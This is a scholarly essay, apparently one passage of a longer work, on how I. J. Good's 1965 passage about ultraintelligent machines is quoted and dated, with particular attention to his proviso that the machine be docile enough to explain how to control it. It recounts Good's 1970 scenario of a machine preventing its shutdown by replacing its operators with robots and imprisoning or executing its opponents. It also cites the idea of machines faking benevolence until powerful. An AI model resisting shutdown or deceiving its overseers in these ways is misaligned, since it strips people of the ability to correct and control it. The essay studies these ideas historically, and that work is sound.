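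Even with the sentence restored, a quotation can mislead. The quotation page at organism.earth includes the sentence but not the proviso, so Good appears to want the machine soon and unconditionally, which is further from the paper than anything Ann would conclude. A writer who only needs to indicate Good's attitude could simply say that he thought human survival depended on building such a machine soon, though he wasn't sure it would do more good than harm.

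### Two abstracts

Many people first find the paper through a catalog entry, and two quite different abstracts are in circulation. Bradbury's transcription has no abstract, so both were probably added later.

The excerpt in Virginia Tech's record for Good consists of the paper's first two paragraphs, so readers learn at once that Good thought human survival was at stake. The excerpt does not define an ultraintelligent machine or mention an intelligence explosion or controlling the machine.

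The other abstract appears, in identical words, in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography, which lists Good, and in the organism.earth library's entry for Good. Neither gives a source for it. Catalogs often take abstracts from a publisher's online listing, which may be what happened here. Whoever wrote it made six sentences out of Good's own, with small changes:

| Sentence in the abstract | Where Good's version stands |
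|---|---|
| Definition of the machine | Section 2, first sentence |
| It could design even better machines | Section 2, second sentence, as far as the semicolon |
| Designing it requires understanding the brain or human thought | Section 1, second sentence |
| The subassembly theory partly explains meaning and recall | Section 9 |
| The theory sheds light on memory and meaning, which the machine will need | Section 1, third paragraph |
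| The theory explains various psychological effects | Section 9 |

Whoever made this abstract used the paper's second sentence but left out the first, on human survival. A writer who starts quoting on page 33 could explain that omission by saying the opening sentence was two pages earlier, but that explanation doesn't work here. The abstract also stops quoting section 2 at the semicolon, just before the words about the intelligence explosion.

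Those choices can be defended, because an abstract mostly about the brain may reflect the paper's proportions better than the other abstract does. But a reader who saw only this version would take the paper for a theory of memory with an engineering application, and would not know that Good thought human survival depended on building the machine.

Anyone who searches a catalog of abstracts for "intelligence explosion" will miss the paper that made the phrase famous.

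## What is lost without the condition that the machine be docile

Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but he adds a condition that begins with "provided that": the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A quotation that stops at "make" drops the condition, so the claim seems to cover any ultraintelligent machine, docile or not. A writer who starts two pages too late can miss the paper's opening sentence, but the proviso is harder to miss because it finishes the sentence being quoted.

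### "Provided that"

Cohen (2004), in *Chapter 7*, a set of notes for a logic course, lists "Q provided that P" among the English ways of saying "if P, then Q". Such a conditional is false only when P is true and Q is false. Good's sentence would therefore be false only if the machine were docile enough and people still had to invent things. The shortened sentence would also be false if the machine were not docile and people still had to invent things, a possibility Good added the proviso to allow for.

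"Provided that" can also mean, more strongly, that people can stop inventing if and only if the machine is docile enough. The table includes both meanings.

| Is the machine docile enough? | Must people still invent things? | Good's sentence, as "if" | Good's sentence, as "if and only if" | Shortened sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | True | True |
| Yes | Yes | False | False | False |
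| No | No | True | False | True |
| No | Yes | True | True | False |

Suppose someone builds the machine, which Ann gave one chance in ten of being docile. If she had seen only the shortened sentence, and believed it, she would be certain that people could stop inventing, whatever her doubts about docility. If she believed the full sentence, she could say only that the chance that people could stop inventing was at least one in ten, or exactly one in ten on the stronger meaning.

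Literally, "provided that" probably means no more than "if". Von Fintel (2001) argues in *Conditional Strengthening* that hearers who take "if" to mean "only if" are adding an inference, because the literal meaning covers only the situations in which the condition holds. The inference is often sensible. If a student's parents say she can borrow the car provided that she fills the tank, she will assume that she can't borrow it otherwise.

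Good also uses "provided that" in his introduction, where he writes that an artificial neural network will largely take care of semantics "provided that the parameters are correctly chosen" and its designers connect it properly to its input and output. In the next sentence he restates this as "if these conditions are met", so he treats "provided that" as "if". But he would hardly have listed the conditions if he thought the network would learn just as well without them. Similarly, in the proviso about docility, Good says only what would follow if the machine were docile, but he strongly hints that otherwise people would still have inventing to do.

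### What people would still need to invent

Prospect quotes the last-invention claim without the proviso, then says that, if films like the *Terminator* series are right, the machine could be the last invention "we ever can make". The wordplay replaces Good's "need" with "can", so the phrase describes a murderous machine that would end human invention rather than a docile one that might make it unnecessary. Without the proviso, a reader who half remembers the phrase "last invention" could apply it to either machine.

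The word "need" may also explain why Good's condition is about control. A method of controlling an ultraintelligent machine would itself be an important invention. If the machine won't tell people how to control it, they still have to invent a method themselves, so the machine wasn't the last invention they needed to make. Good doesn't spell this out, but it would closely connect the two halves of his sentence. It also gives some support to the "only if" meaning.

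Good doesn't describe a machine that doesn't meet the condition. Such a machine might ignore people, who would then go on inventing much as before. It might supply new medicines and engines but refuse to explain how to restrain it. Or it might wipe people out, which would make the last-invention claim true only because nobody would be left to need another invention. Good knew about that last possibility, since he mentioned the extermination of the human race in a 1959 lecture that Stafforini quotes.

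### Instructions from the machine

In Good's sentence, the machine tells people how to control it after it has been built, whereas engineers usually want to know how to control a machine before they switch it on. Good's condition looks circular, because people would seem to need control of the machine before they could rely on its instructions.

The condition isn't completely circular, since a machine could be willing to answer a question without being under anyone's lasting control. A bank that hires a retired safecracker to advise it on locks depends on his goodwill while he is advising, but once the locks are installed it can rely on them instead.

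Good describes a similar change of roles a few paragraphs later. He wants the machine fluent in ordinary language so that its human instructor can teach it quickly, and so that later it "will be able to teach the instructor rapidly". "Docile" suits a pupil, since it comes from a Latin word meaning easily taught. Good uses the word only once, so he may not have had the older sense in mind. But he did expect people to train the machine by reward and punishment, and he would need it to stay helpful after it had surpassed its teachers.

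The safecracker could also lie. MIRI points out that machines with almost any goals might do best by "faking benevolence until they are powerful", which would make them very hard to test for safety. Such a machine would probably tell people how to control it, but the method wouldn't work. Good must mean that the machine tells the truth, but people much less intelligent than the machine would have trouble checking.

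People would also have to use the method the machine suggested for controlling it. Vinge argues that any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would leave it clearly less capable than an unrestrained one, so human competition would favor the more dangerous kind. He means rules that people build into the machine, but a method the machine suggested could have the same drawback.

The proviso concerns the first ultraintelligent machine, and instructions for controlling that machine might be useless for its successors or for whatever it became. In the next paragraph, Good says that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition", and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

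Good overstates what a docile machine would guarantee. Such a machine could tell people how to control it and still not be the last invention they need to make, because they might ignore the advice or the advice might become outdated.

### Barrat's reading and a milder one

Barrat takes the proviso to show that Good was "acutely aware" that such machines "could blow up in our faces". He then adds, "He doesn't believe we will even know how to do it", where "it" means keeping the machine under control. This is a separate claim, because Good might have doubted that people would control the machine without thinking they couldn't work out how.

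On a milder reading, Good expected the machine to be a cooperative adviser, and he left it the problem of control because he planned to leave it most problems. He left other problems to machines too. In his 1962 essay, he writes that nobody needs to work out how intelligent machines would communicate with each other, "since the method would itself be suggested by them". In the later paper, he says that designing a language in which every statement could be reduced to a standard form might be logically impossible, or "perhaps it would require an ultraintelligent machine to do it!" He doesn't sound worried in either remark. His leaving the method of control to the machine is therefore weak evidence that he despaired of people finding one.

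Other parts of the 1962 essay also support the milder reading. When Good proposes that the United Nations control the single machine he hopes for, he seems to assume that somebody can control it. He says the machines could give useful political advice if they were "properly 'motivated'", then considers the objection that they couldn't have motives because they don't feel pleasure or pain. He replies that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, and that machines might have feelings after all. He is arguing that people could motivate a machine at all, and pays little attention to what would happen if they gave it the wrong motives.

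The one bad motive Good does discuss is selfishness. In the essay, a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and people could get around this "by permitting the machine to improve itself". When he returns to the problem in the paper, the machine improves itself by acquiring new equipment, and he doesn't mention permission. He may have been writing more briefly, or he may have become less sure that people would be in charge.

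Barrat is right that Good didn't take control for granted. People seldom write "provided that" about something they consider certain, and Good's remarks about the machine's uncertain worth and a redundant human race would be hard to explain if he had been sure that people could control the machine.

The claim that people wouldn't know how to control the machine is less well supported. Good says that it would be enough for the machine to tell them, which doesn't rule out other ways. Even if "provided that" means "only if", it follows only that people would have to invent a method themselves if the machine wouldn't supply one, and they might succeed. Barrat's inference is still reasonable, because a writer who thought engineers could control the machine would more naturally have written "provided that we can control it". Anyone who repeats the inference should present it as Barrat's.

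Good may have hoped for a cooperative adviser while knowing he might not get one. This reading would resolve much of the disagreement, and it fits both the essay and the paper better than the view that he felt either dread or complete confidence.

The blogger at flyingpenguin objects to the word "docile" and compares Good's condition to the view of some men that it was dangerous to let women read and speak, and to denying Black Americans an education. The comparison has some force if the machine has interests of its own, a possibility Good took seriously enough to ask whether it could feel pain. The blogger also says that Good treats intelligence as "entirely zero sum", but nothing in the passage supports that, since machines could leave human intelligence far behind without making anyone less intelligent.

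### What Good found curious

After the proviso, Good writes that it is curious that "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". He could be referring to any of four things:

- the intelligence explosion
- the last-invention claim
- the need to keep the machine under control
- the whole third sentence, with its claim and its condition

The remark's position suggests that "this" refers to the third sentence or its last words, because "this" usually refers to something the reader has just seen. Science fiction also gives a reason to think that Good meant control. The blogger at flyingpenguin connects his remark with *Frankenstein*, in which a creature turns on its maker. MIRI mentions Isaac Asimov's stories about robots with built-in rules against harming people, and many of those stories show how the rules could go wrong. If Good wanted something that novelists discussed and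 scientists ignored, control was an obvious choice.

But the surrounding text suggests that "point" refers to the explosion. Good next tells the story of the machine that refuses to design a better one, which is about the design step, and then turns to Bowden, who had overlooked the explosion. He has also just cited three of his own earlier pieces in support of the explosion, and someone who has made a point three times in print is likely to notice how seldom others make it. "Point" would also be an odd word for the docility condition, which Good has mentioned but not argued for.

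Good uses the phrase "outside of science fiction" again three paragraphs after the passage, this time about the machine's value, the redundancy of the human race and the other effects he has been describing. So he associated science fiction with the dangers of such machines as well as with the explosion. By "this point" in the passage, he most likely means the explosion, or perhaps the last-invention claim he draws from it, but the evidence doesn't rule out that he means keeping the machine under control.

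If a writer cut the proviso but kept the remark about science fiction, readers could only take Good to be complaining that people overlook the explosion or what it would mean for inventors, and not the problem of controlling the machine. None of the sixteen quotations does this, because none includes the remark. The mistake is more likely in a paraphrase, because someone who knows only the shortened sentence and hears that Good wanted people to take science fiction seriously has no reason to think of machines that get out of control.

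A reader with the whole paragraph can make the opposite mistake and present Good as complaining in the 1960s that scientists were neglecting the control of AI. He may have been, but that reading depends on the less likely meaning of "this point".

### Good's own shorter version

The best defense of ending the quotation at "make" is that Good did much the same himself. In his closing forecast, he repeated the claim about the last invention without the proviso, giving the intelligence explosion as his reason, so he presumably didn't think the proviso essential every time. Writers who drop it can fairly say that they haven't reversed his opinion.

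However, the closing forecast is also qualified. Good writes that it is "more probable than not" that someone will build the machine within the century "and that it will be" the last invention people need to make, so the probability applies to both claims. The last-invention claim has a condition attached on page 33 and a probability on page 78. The shortened quotation has neither, so it is more confident than anything Good wrote about the last invention in this paper.

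The forecast may also imply that the machine, if built, would probably be docile. Suppose Good put the chance of someone building it by 2000 at 60 percent. For both parts of the forecast together to be more probable than not, the chance that the machine, once built, would be the last invention people needed must be more than 0.5 divided by 0.6, or about 83 percent. If the proviso means "only if", the machine must be at least that likely to be docile. A higher chance of building the machine would lower this minimum, but never below 50 percent.

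This would make Good fairly optimistic about docility, which supports the milder reading. But that optimism doesn't follow if the proviso means only "if", and he may not have been thinking about the proviso when he wrote the forecast. He never gives odds on docility in the paper, and two sentences forty-five pages apart are too little evidence to attribute any to him.

The reason Good gives in the forecast, that the machine will lead to an intelligence explosion, also needs something like the proviso, even though he doesn't repeat it there. An intelligence explosion would make machines far better inventors than people, but it wouldn't guarantee that they invented anything for people. If they pursued their own projects and ignored human needs, people would still have to make their own tools and medicines.

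The defense works well for someone who quotes the closing forecast with its odds and reason, but it is much weaker for someone who cuts the sentence on page 33. Anyone who reads the paper in order has seen the condition by page 78, while the reader of a shortened quotation may never see it.

### The opening sentence and the proviso together

If an uncontrolled machine would be dangerous, the two parts that Barrat found missing together imply that people need an ultraintelligent machine to survive but can use it safely only if it helps them control it. Good doesn't quite say this, because his proviso strictly limits only his claim that the machine would be the last invention people need to make. He would probably have accepted the danger, since he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative.

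Good seems to call for speed in the opening sentence and for caution in the proviso. He could consistently want both if Barrat is right that people wouldn't know how to control the machine until it told them. Another fifty years of research might produce a more docile machine, but not the instructions that only the machine could give. On this reading, Good expected the method of control to arrive with the machine, so people would have to build it before they knew how to control it.

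The shortened versions leave out different parts of this position. Vinge and the two others who print the proviso without the opening sentence convey the danger but not the urgency, so people appear free to leave the machine unbuilt. The organism.earth page and the paper on legal reasoning omit the danger but still present the machine as urgent. Six of the eleven quotations that reach the last-invention claim include neither, so the machine appears to be an enormous convenience that nobody has to build or control.

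The opening sentence is especially easy to take as a promise when it appears without the proviso. In a post for the hundredth anniversary of Good's birth, the chip company Graphcore (2016) introduces that sentence by saying he "fundamentally believed" such machines would benefit humanity. Good did think people needed the machine. But even his claim that it would free them from having to invent things applied only if the machine was docile enough to help them control it.

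## What Good wrote before and after 1965

Good wrote about machines more intelligent than people in at least seven pieces over nearly fifty years. The other six help show which shortened version of the 1965 passage misrepresents him most, because leaving out a point he made in several pieces distorts his views more than leaving out one he made only once. Good cites three of the six in the passage.

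### The references that quotations drop

After the words "left far behind", Good cites references 22, 34 and 44 in parentheses. People who quote the sentence usually leave the citation out. Barrat, for example, goes straight on to the next sentence without an ellipsis. Omitting reference numbers is normal and doesn't change the sentence's meaning, but readers then don't learn that Good had made the point before, or where.

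The numbers are easy to match to the wrong works because Good's list has an extra entry, 16a, between 16 and 17. If a reader or a database numbers the entries in order, every number after 16a will be one higher than Good's. By that count, the 22nd entry is his 1950 book on probability, the 34th is an article on whether a machine could make probability judgments, and the 44th is an essay on whether an android could feel pain. Two of those are about intelligent machines, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

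By Good's own numbering, the references are:

- [22], a 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree, page 107
- [34], a 1959 IBM research report on perceptrons
- [44], his 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence

This list comes from Bradbury's transcription, which could contain errors, but it can be checked against the 1962 essay. In a note there on the word "explosive", Good cites the same page of the 1951 review and the same IBM report. The third reference on the list is the 1962 essay itself, which describes an explosion in similar words.

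The earliest of the three gives the least support. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, wrote that a machine would probably cross the threshold from man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming". This resembles the design step of the later argument, since a machine that writes its own programs is working on itself. But the sentence doesn't mention an explosion after the threshold, and Good says only "probably", though he cites it in the later paper to support "unquestionably".

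### The IBM lecture

The second reference is much closer to the passage. Good gave the lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on December 17, 1958, while working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service. IBM issued it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959).

Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to sort shapes without a programmed definition of each one. Good liked the idea better than the results. The first contribution he credited to Rosenblatt was choosing a good name, and he saw no point in quoting Rosenblatt's theorems because Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn them all.

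On page 17, the last before the references, Good considers what would happen if such work succeeded. Once people had a good enough machine, which might cost $100 million, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He says the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

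Good follows the same order in the 1965 passage as in the lecture. He describes the explosion, then something people will no longer need to do (work in the lecture, invent in the paper), then a condition about the machines. Ending the 1965 quotation at "make" cuts the condition, and this is the point in the lecture where Good went on to mention extermination.

But the lecture's condition is that people give the machines an aim, whereas the paper's is that the machine tells people how to control it. Good may have become less confident that designers could set that aim. Or he may have been describing two steps of the same job, in which designers give the machine a helpful aim and the machine then explains how to restrain it. The paper's proviso would then be less circular than it looks, because people would have done something to make the machine docile before asking it for advice. Good doesn't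 connect the two texts in this way, and he doesn't explain in the lecture how anyone would give a machine an aim.

The lecture also comes closer than the passage to describing the repeated improvement on which the argument depends. Good defines learning as using experience to improve one's procedure for reaching an aim. A learner might also improve its method of making improvements, which he calls learning of type II, "and so on". He suggests that an automaton could reward itself for finding a better way to classify its experiences, and so could sometimes improve without responding to the outside world. He is discussing learning in general here, seven or eight pages before he turns to the intelligence explosion, and he doesn't use the idea to support it.

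In the lecture's final paragraph, Good says that a mechanical brain probably won't be really useful until it is near a "critical size". If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many "exceedingly good ones". He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would "lengthen the transition period" and give people a chance to adapt.

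Good's wish for a longer transition is consistent with the paper's opening sentence, which calls for an early machine. He didn't propose delaying the machine. He wanted people to gain experience with weaker ones first, which is a reason to start work early. In 1965, however, he gives a different reason, and he doesn't suggest in the lecture that humanity would die out without the machine.

Good described the intelligence explosion in a lecture at IBM in 1958, which Barrat overlooks when he explains where the idea came from. Barrat says that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, and that the idea was "born" with the talks Good gave two years later. He is still right to connect the idea with neural networks, since Good raised it at the end of a lecture about them.

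### The 1962 essay

In the essay, Good describes how people might reach an intelligence explosion. He thinks the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the cost. A further "small percentage increase in cost" would let them build "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one.

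The argument depends on genius costing little more than ordinary ability. Good seems to have become more cautious about this, because in the later paper he thinks ultraintelligence might cost double.

The essay also contains the word "unquestionably", but Good applies it there to "an explosive development in science". He explains in a note that "explosive" means "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". A reader who followed reference 44 to find out what Good meant by an explosion would therefore find a weaker claim than the one in the passage. Science could move faster than ever before without runaway growth in machine intelligence, and Good says only that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". In the 1965 passage, the explosion is in intelligence, and people are "left far behind".

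Good also suggests, though not in the passage, that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organize, just as businesses and countries can be too large. He offers other explanations for the evidence for this, such as the size of the human head, and thinks it "odds on" that machines have no such limit. An editorial note at the end of the essay adds that even a very good artificial intelligence might not solve some problems, such as those of psychical research, for a long time.

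Most of what Good says about control in the essay is political, such as his proposal for a single machine under the United Nations. He also describes cheap robots that would put people out of work. They would take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines. He doesn't discuss what a robot would do if its orders conflicted with the main machine's goals.

Good had a different answer to the problem of control each time. In the lecture it was the right aim, in the essay it was "proper" motivation and the United Nations, and in the paper it was instructions from the machine. He hadn't settled on a method, but he kept saying that people needed one. The essay also has a "provided that" clause, which says the machines would make an effective deus ex machina only "provided that the suggestions made by the machines were sensible".

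Good was less consistent about dates. In the lecture, he guesses that a really useful artificial brain will take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if people build one within a century at all. That gives a range from about 1972 to 1988, with 1978 in the middle, and he guesses 1978 again in the essay. The paper closes by forecasting that the machine will more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast is compatible with 1978 but much less specific, so writers who quote it are quoting one of his more cautious predictions.

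### 1970 and 1982

Good returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good 1970). According to its abstract, he mentions his earlier published argument suggesting that people will build an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades". He emphasizes "its promise and dangers" and proposes an association to deal with the dangers. He also mentions a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerized international cooperation.

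*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk on the discussion site LessWrong, includes several longer extracts. In one, Good says that even if the chance of the machine arriving soon is small, the effects would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it isn't too early to consider them. He says his main reason for raising the matter is his hope that people will have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and safeguards by 1980.

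Good then considers the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off. In the extract that lukeprog prints, he explains how it might prevent this:

1. The machine recommends who should operate it, and recommends paying them well.
2. It selects older men, who won't worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces them with robots, so that nobody can switch it off.
4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later imprisoned or executed if necessary.

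Good welcomed political advice from machines in 1962, and in his 1965 proviso he relied on a machine's advice about how to keep it under control. By 1970 he had seen that a machine could at first gain control simply by giving advice. He concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", "if possible", as they should with politicians.

This scenario makes it harder to believe that Good simply trusted the machine to be a helpful adviser, but it is weaker evidence of what he believed in 1965, because he may have thought of it later. His belief that motivation mattered is easier to trace to before 1965, since in 1958 he had asked for machines that aim to serve people.

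In another extract in lukeprog's timeline, Good imagines machines taking over and people becoming "redundant and ultimately extinct". If machines can't be conscious, he says, only a "zombie world" would remain, complex but pointless. He gives that world a utility of zero, which he thinks is preferable to the negative utility of societies in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

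None of these extracts contains the last-invention claim, so we can't tell from them whether Good attached the proviso to it again in 1970. The worry behind the proviso took up only half a sentence in 1965, but the extracts show that it had since become a main reason for his writing.

A short extract from 1982, the year of Good's paper *Ethical Machines*, is closer to the proviso. lukeprog quotes Good as saying that the problems of philosophy are "nowhere near solution" after 2,500 years. Good asks whether people must solve them before they can design an adequate ethical machine. He says the alternative of building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them "cannot be ruled out".

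This extract doesn't repeat the last-invention claim either, but as in the proviso, people build the machine before it tells them something they needed to know about making it safe. The difficulty is also the same, because people would be asking for ethical guidance from a machine that might not be ethical. Good treats the approach only as a possibility, but his willingness to consider it supports Barrat's view that, by 1982 at least, Good doubted people would work out the answers beforehand.

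### The 1998 note

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. According to Barrat, Good wrote one in the third person and submitted it, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After Good's death, his friend and longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy. Barrat thinks probably only she knew it existed. He printed part of it in *Our Final Invention*.

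In the part Barrat prints, Good quotes the paper's opening sentence and says he wrote it during the Cold War. He "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thinks that international competition means we cannot prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". He then repeats his old remark that man will probably construct the deus ex machina in his own image.

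The evidence for the note is one printed extract from one private copy. Barrat's version includes an ellipsis and bracketed additions, and a reader can't compare it with the rest of the biography. It does have some support, because Pendleton had already told Barrat that Good had changed his mind when she remembered the occasion and found the document. The extract also quotes both sentences from the paper's first page correctly. A writer who uses the note should still say that it is an unpublished biography and that the text comes from Barrat.

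With the one word changed, the sentence is imprecise. "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine" literally means that people will not die out unless someone builds the machine early. Good surely meant that building it would lead to extinction. He was making a grim joke out of his own best line. The word "suspects" leaves room for doubt, but he is more definite that people can't stop the machines from taking over.

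The note shows that Good changed his mind, because he contrasts what he wrote during the Cold War with what he "now" suspects. His reason is also new. In 1962 he imagined an American and a Russian machine joining together and perhaps leading to world government, and in 1970 he was still discussing computerized cooperation between nations. By 1998 he expected competition between nations to defeat any attempt to keep control.

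Barrat exaggerates the change when he calls the note "a footnote that turned everything around". Good had named extermination as a possible result forty years earlier. He changed his mind about how likely it was and whether people could do anything about it. Pendleton's first description, that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, could also mislead. In the extract, Good accepts that machines will become powerful enough to take over but doubts that people will survive it.

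For the same reason, writers should not treat the note, which is a retraction, as proof that Good "really" meant extinction in the opening sentence in 1965. In the paper, Good expected the machine to give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". In 1970 he wanted an association and a discussion of safeguards, which would have made little sense if he already thought a takeover was unavoidable. In 1982 he was still willing to consider building the machine first and asking it for help, so his pessimism probably came later.

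It is equally wrong to present the opening sentence as Good's final view. Graphcore's anniversary post, published three years after Barrat printed the note, treats the sentence as what Good believed.

### Which shortened version fits him worst

The table compares what Good wrote about control and human survival from 1959 on. Quotations of the 1965 passage most often omit the parts on these two subjects. For 1970, 1982 and 1998, the table covers only the extracts and abstract discussed above.

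| Year | What he says about control | Does he say that people need the machine to survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Give the machines the aim of serving people | No |
| 1962 | Motivate them properly, and put a single machine under the United Nations | No |
| 1965 | The machine must be docile enough to explain how to control it | Yes, in the opening sentence |
| 1970 | Discuss safeguards, and watch the machines' motivation | No |
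| 1982 | Perhaps build the machine first and ask it to solve the problems of ethics | No |
| 1998 | People can't prevent a takeover | He quotes the sentence and takes it back |

The worst version by this test restores the opening sentence but still cuts the proviso, leaving a claim that Good made in one paper and later took back, without the concern that he expressed for forty years. Of the sixteen quotations, those on the organism.earth page and in the paper on legal reasoning do this. The legal paper adds that Good wanted the machine soon "rather than emphasizing the dangers". This describes him poorly, since he had already written about the extermination of the human race.

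The common version, which omits the opening sentence and stops at "make", does the next most harm because it gives no sign that Good thought people had to do anything about control. Quotations that end at "left far behind" do less harm because they leave out the claim that people will never need to make another invention.

Vinge and Bostrom keep the proviso but omit the opening sentence, and their version is the closest to what Good believed over his whole career. But Good opened the 1965 paper with human survival and plainly wanted readers to notice it, so the omission matters when a writer is describing that paper rather than Good's views in general.

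In 1993, Vinge complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences." That is a fair criticism of the passage, but by then Good had described elsewhere machines imprisoning and executing their opponents. Reference 34 would also have led Vinge to the lecture with the warning about extermination.

At least one early reader, Julius Lukasiewicz, kept more of Good's position than most later quotations do. In a 1974 passage quoted by lukeprog, he wrote that human survival "may depend" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine may take over and make the human race redundant. Lukasiewicz left out the proviso but included both the hope and the danger, and his "may depend" is a weaker claim than Good's opening sentence.

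## When the paper was written and published, and how it is misdated

Good drafted his paper in 1963, revised it in 1964 and published it in 1965, in a volume that its publisher now dates 1966. Writers have dated the paper to all four years. The difference hardly matters for many purposes, because a forecast about the end of the twentieth century is much the same whether Good made it in 1963 or 1966. It matters more when someone uses the date to explain what he was thinking about or to say who had the idea first.

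### From the talks to the printed volume

Most of the dates come from a note Good attached to the title. He based the paper on two talks, one in October 1962 at a conference on "biocommunications" at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the other in January 1963 at the winter meetings of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. He completed the first draft in April 1963 and a "slightly amended version" in May 1964.

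The January talk also exists as a separate paper. In *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List*, Good (2003) includes a twelve-page piece on semantics and artificial intelligence among the preprints for that meeting. He calls the later paper a "much-expanded version" of it, and at fifty-eight pages it is nearly five times as long. The correct date for the twelve-page piece is 1963, but it has a different title and can't contain everything in the later paper. Two paragraphs after the passage, for example, Good mentions a remark that someone made at the January meetings and says he doesn't know whether it got into the published report, so he must have written that part after the meetings.

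Other details fit the note. Good thanks Mrs. Euthie Anthony of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) for typing the paper, and his publication list includes working papers for IDA from April and May 1963. But the addresses under his name are Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory in Berkshire. He took up the Oxford post in 1964, according to Beebe's (2026) bibliography of his work. So he probably wrote the first draft while working with IDA and revised it around the time he moved to Oxford.

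The reference list seems to have changed again after May 1964. It gives 1965 as the year for Good's book *The Estimation of Probabilities*, which came out that March, and for two other items that were still "in press". Good or the editors probably updated the list in late 1964 or early 1965, though Good could have written down the expected year in advance.

Good cites one of the two items in press after suggesting that "some whales are ultraintelligent". That item began as a contribution to a symposium on extraterrestrial life in May 1964, the same month as the amended version, so at least that citation was almost certainly not in the first draft. Four other references have letters after their numbers, such as 78a, which suggests that someone added them after the list was numbered. Two of the four cite articles in earlier volumes of *Advances in Computers*, including one from 1964.

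Good doesn't say what else he changed between the two versions. "Slightly amended" suggests small changes, but he could have added the thirteen-word opening sentence in 1964 and still used that phrase. The note is therefore better evidence for when he wrote the paper as a whole than for when he wrote any one sentence.

Good's paper could be misdated to 2005, because Virginia Tech issued a three-page reprint as a technical report on March 5 of that year. The library record notes that the text comes from volume 6, "©1965", but it lists 2005 as the date of issue, which reference software could easily pick up. The mistake doesn't seem to have spread. The reprint would also be the wrong source for the closing forecast, since it is only three pages long and the paper's conclusions begin on its forty-eighth page.

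### 1965 or 1966

Library catalogs tend to date the volume containing Good's paper to 1965. Texas A&M University lists the electronic edition, *Advances in computers. Volume 6* (Alt and Rubinoff 1965), as "©1965", and a Mexican university's record for *Advances in Computers Vol 6* (Alt and Rubinoff 1965) has the same date. A Slovak university's record for *Advances in Computers, Vol. 6* (Alt, Rubinoff and colleagues 1965) has "New York 1965" without the copyright sign. The computer science bibliography dblp also uses 1965 in its entry for *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965), which lists Good's paper second of six.

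Together, these four records are weaker evidence than they look, because librarians copy records from one another and all four could come from one copyright page. A copyright year also doesn't prove when a book went on sale. A publisher that expects a volume in December may print that year in it and then deliver it in January.

Good's own publication list is better evidence. He dates the paper 1965, and he was careful about delays elsewhere in the list. For example, he records that he wrote a note on Richard's paradox in October 1963 and that the journal *Mind* printed it in 1966. If his paper on ultraintelligent machines had also come out in 1966, he would probably have recorded that too. He gave the year as 1965 again in the 1998 biographical note that Barrat printed. He may have taken the year from the copyright page both times, but he is the person most likely to have noticed if it was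 wrong.

The evidence for 1966 comes from the publisher. Elsevier, which now sells the series under the Academic Press name, lists January 1, 1966 as the publication date of volume 6, Alt and Rubinoff (1966). Crossref, the registry that links scholarly articles to permanent identifiers, also lists 1966 as the print date, but publishers supply those dates themselves, so this is probably not independent evidence.

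Elsevier gives volume 7 of *Advances in Computers* (Alt and Rubinoff 1966) the same date as volume 6, January 1, 1966, and dates volume 5 (Alt and Rubinoff 1964) to January 1, 1964. It is hard to believe that Academic Press released two volumes on one New Year's Day after releasing none in 1965. Whoever built the database probably had only a year for each volume, and the software filled in January 1. The year could still be right for volume 6, but if the series came out annually, a volume between those of 1964 and 1966 belongs in 1965.

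So 1965 is very probably correct. A dated review or a library's receipt stamp from late 1965 would confirm it. Until someone finds one, writers who use 1966 shouldn't be called careless, since they are following the publisher.

### The dates in use

| Date given | Example | Likely source | Is it defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–4 | London Artificial Intelligence Club | The two drafts, from Good's note | As a date of writing, but not of publication |
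| 1964 | flyingpenguin | The amended version, from the same note | As a date of writing, but not of publication |
| 1965 | MIRI | The copyright page | Yes, and it has the best support |
| 1966 | Stafforini's entry for Good | The publisher's online record | Yes, though it is probably a year late |

The earliest date in the table comes from the London Artificial Intelligence Club's *The Hawking Protocol* (2002), a web page about AI safety that quotes the opening sentence and credits it to "I J Good 1963-4". The quotation has the stray hyphen from Bradbury's transcription, so the page's writer probably used that text, which would also explain the date. Bradbury reproduced Good's note about the drafts but put no year of publication at the top, so a reader looking there for a date finds only 1962, 1963 and 1964.

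The blogger at flyingpenguin dated the paper the same way but arrived at a different year, titling the post "Good 1964". The post prints the whole note, so a reader can work out that 1964 is when Good finished revising, but someone who copied only the title would not have the note to go by.

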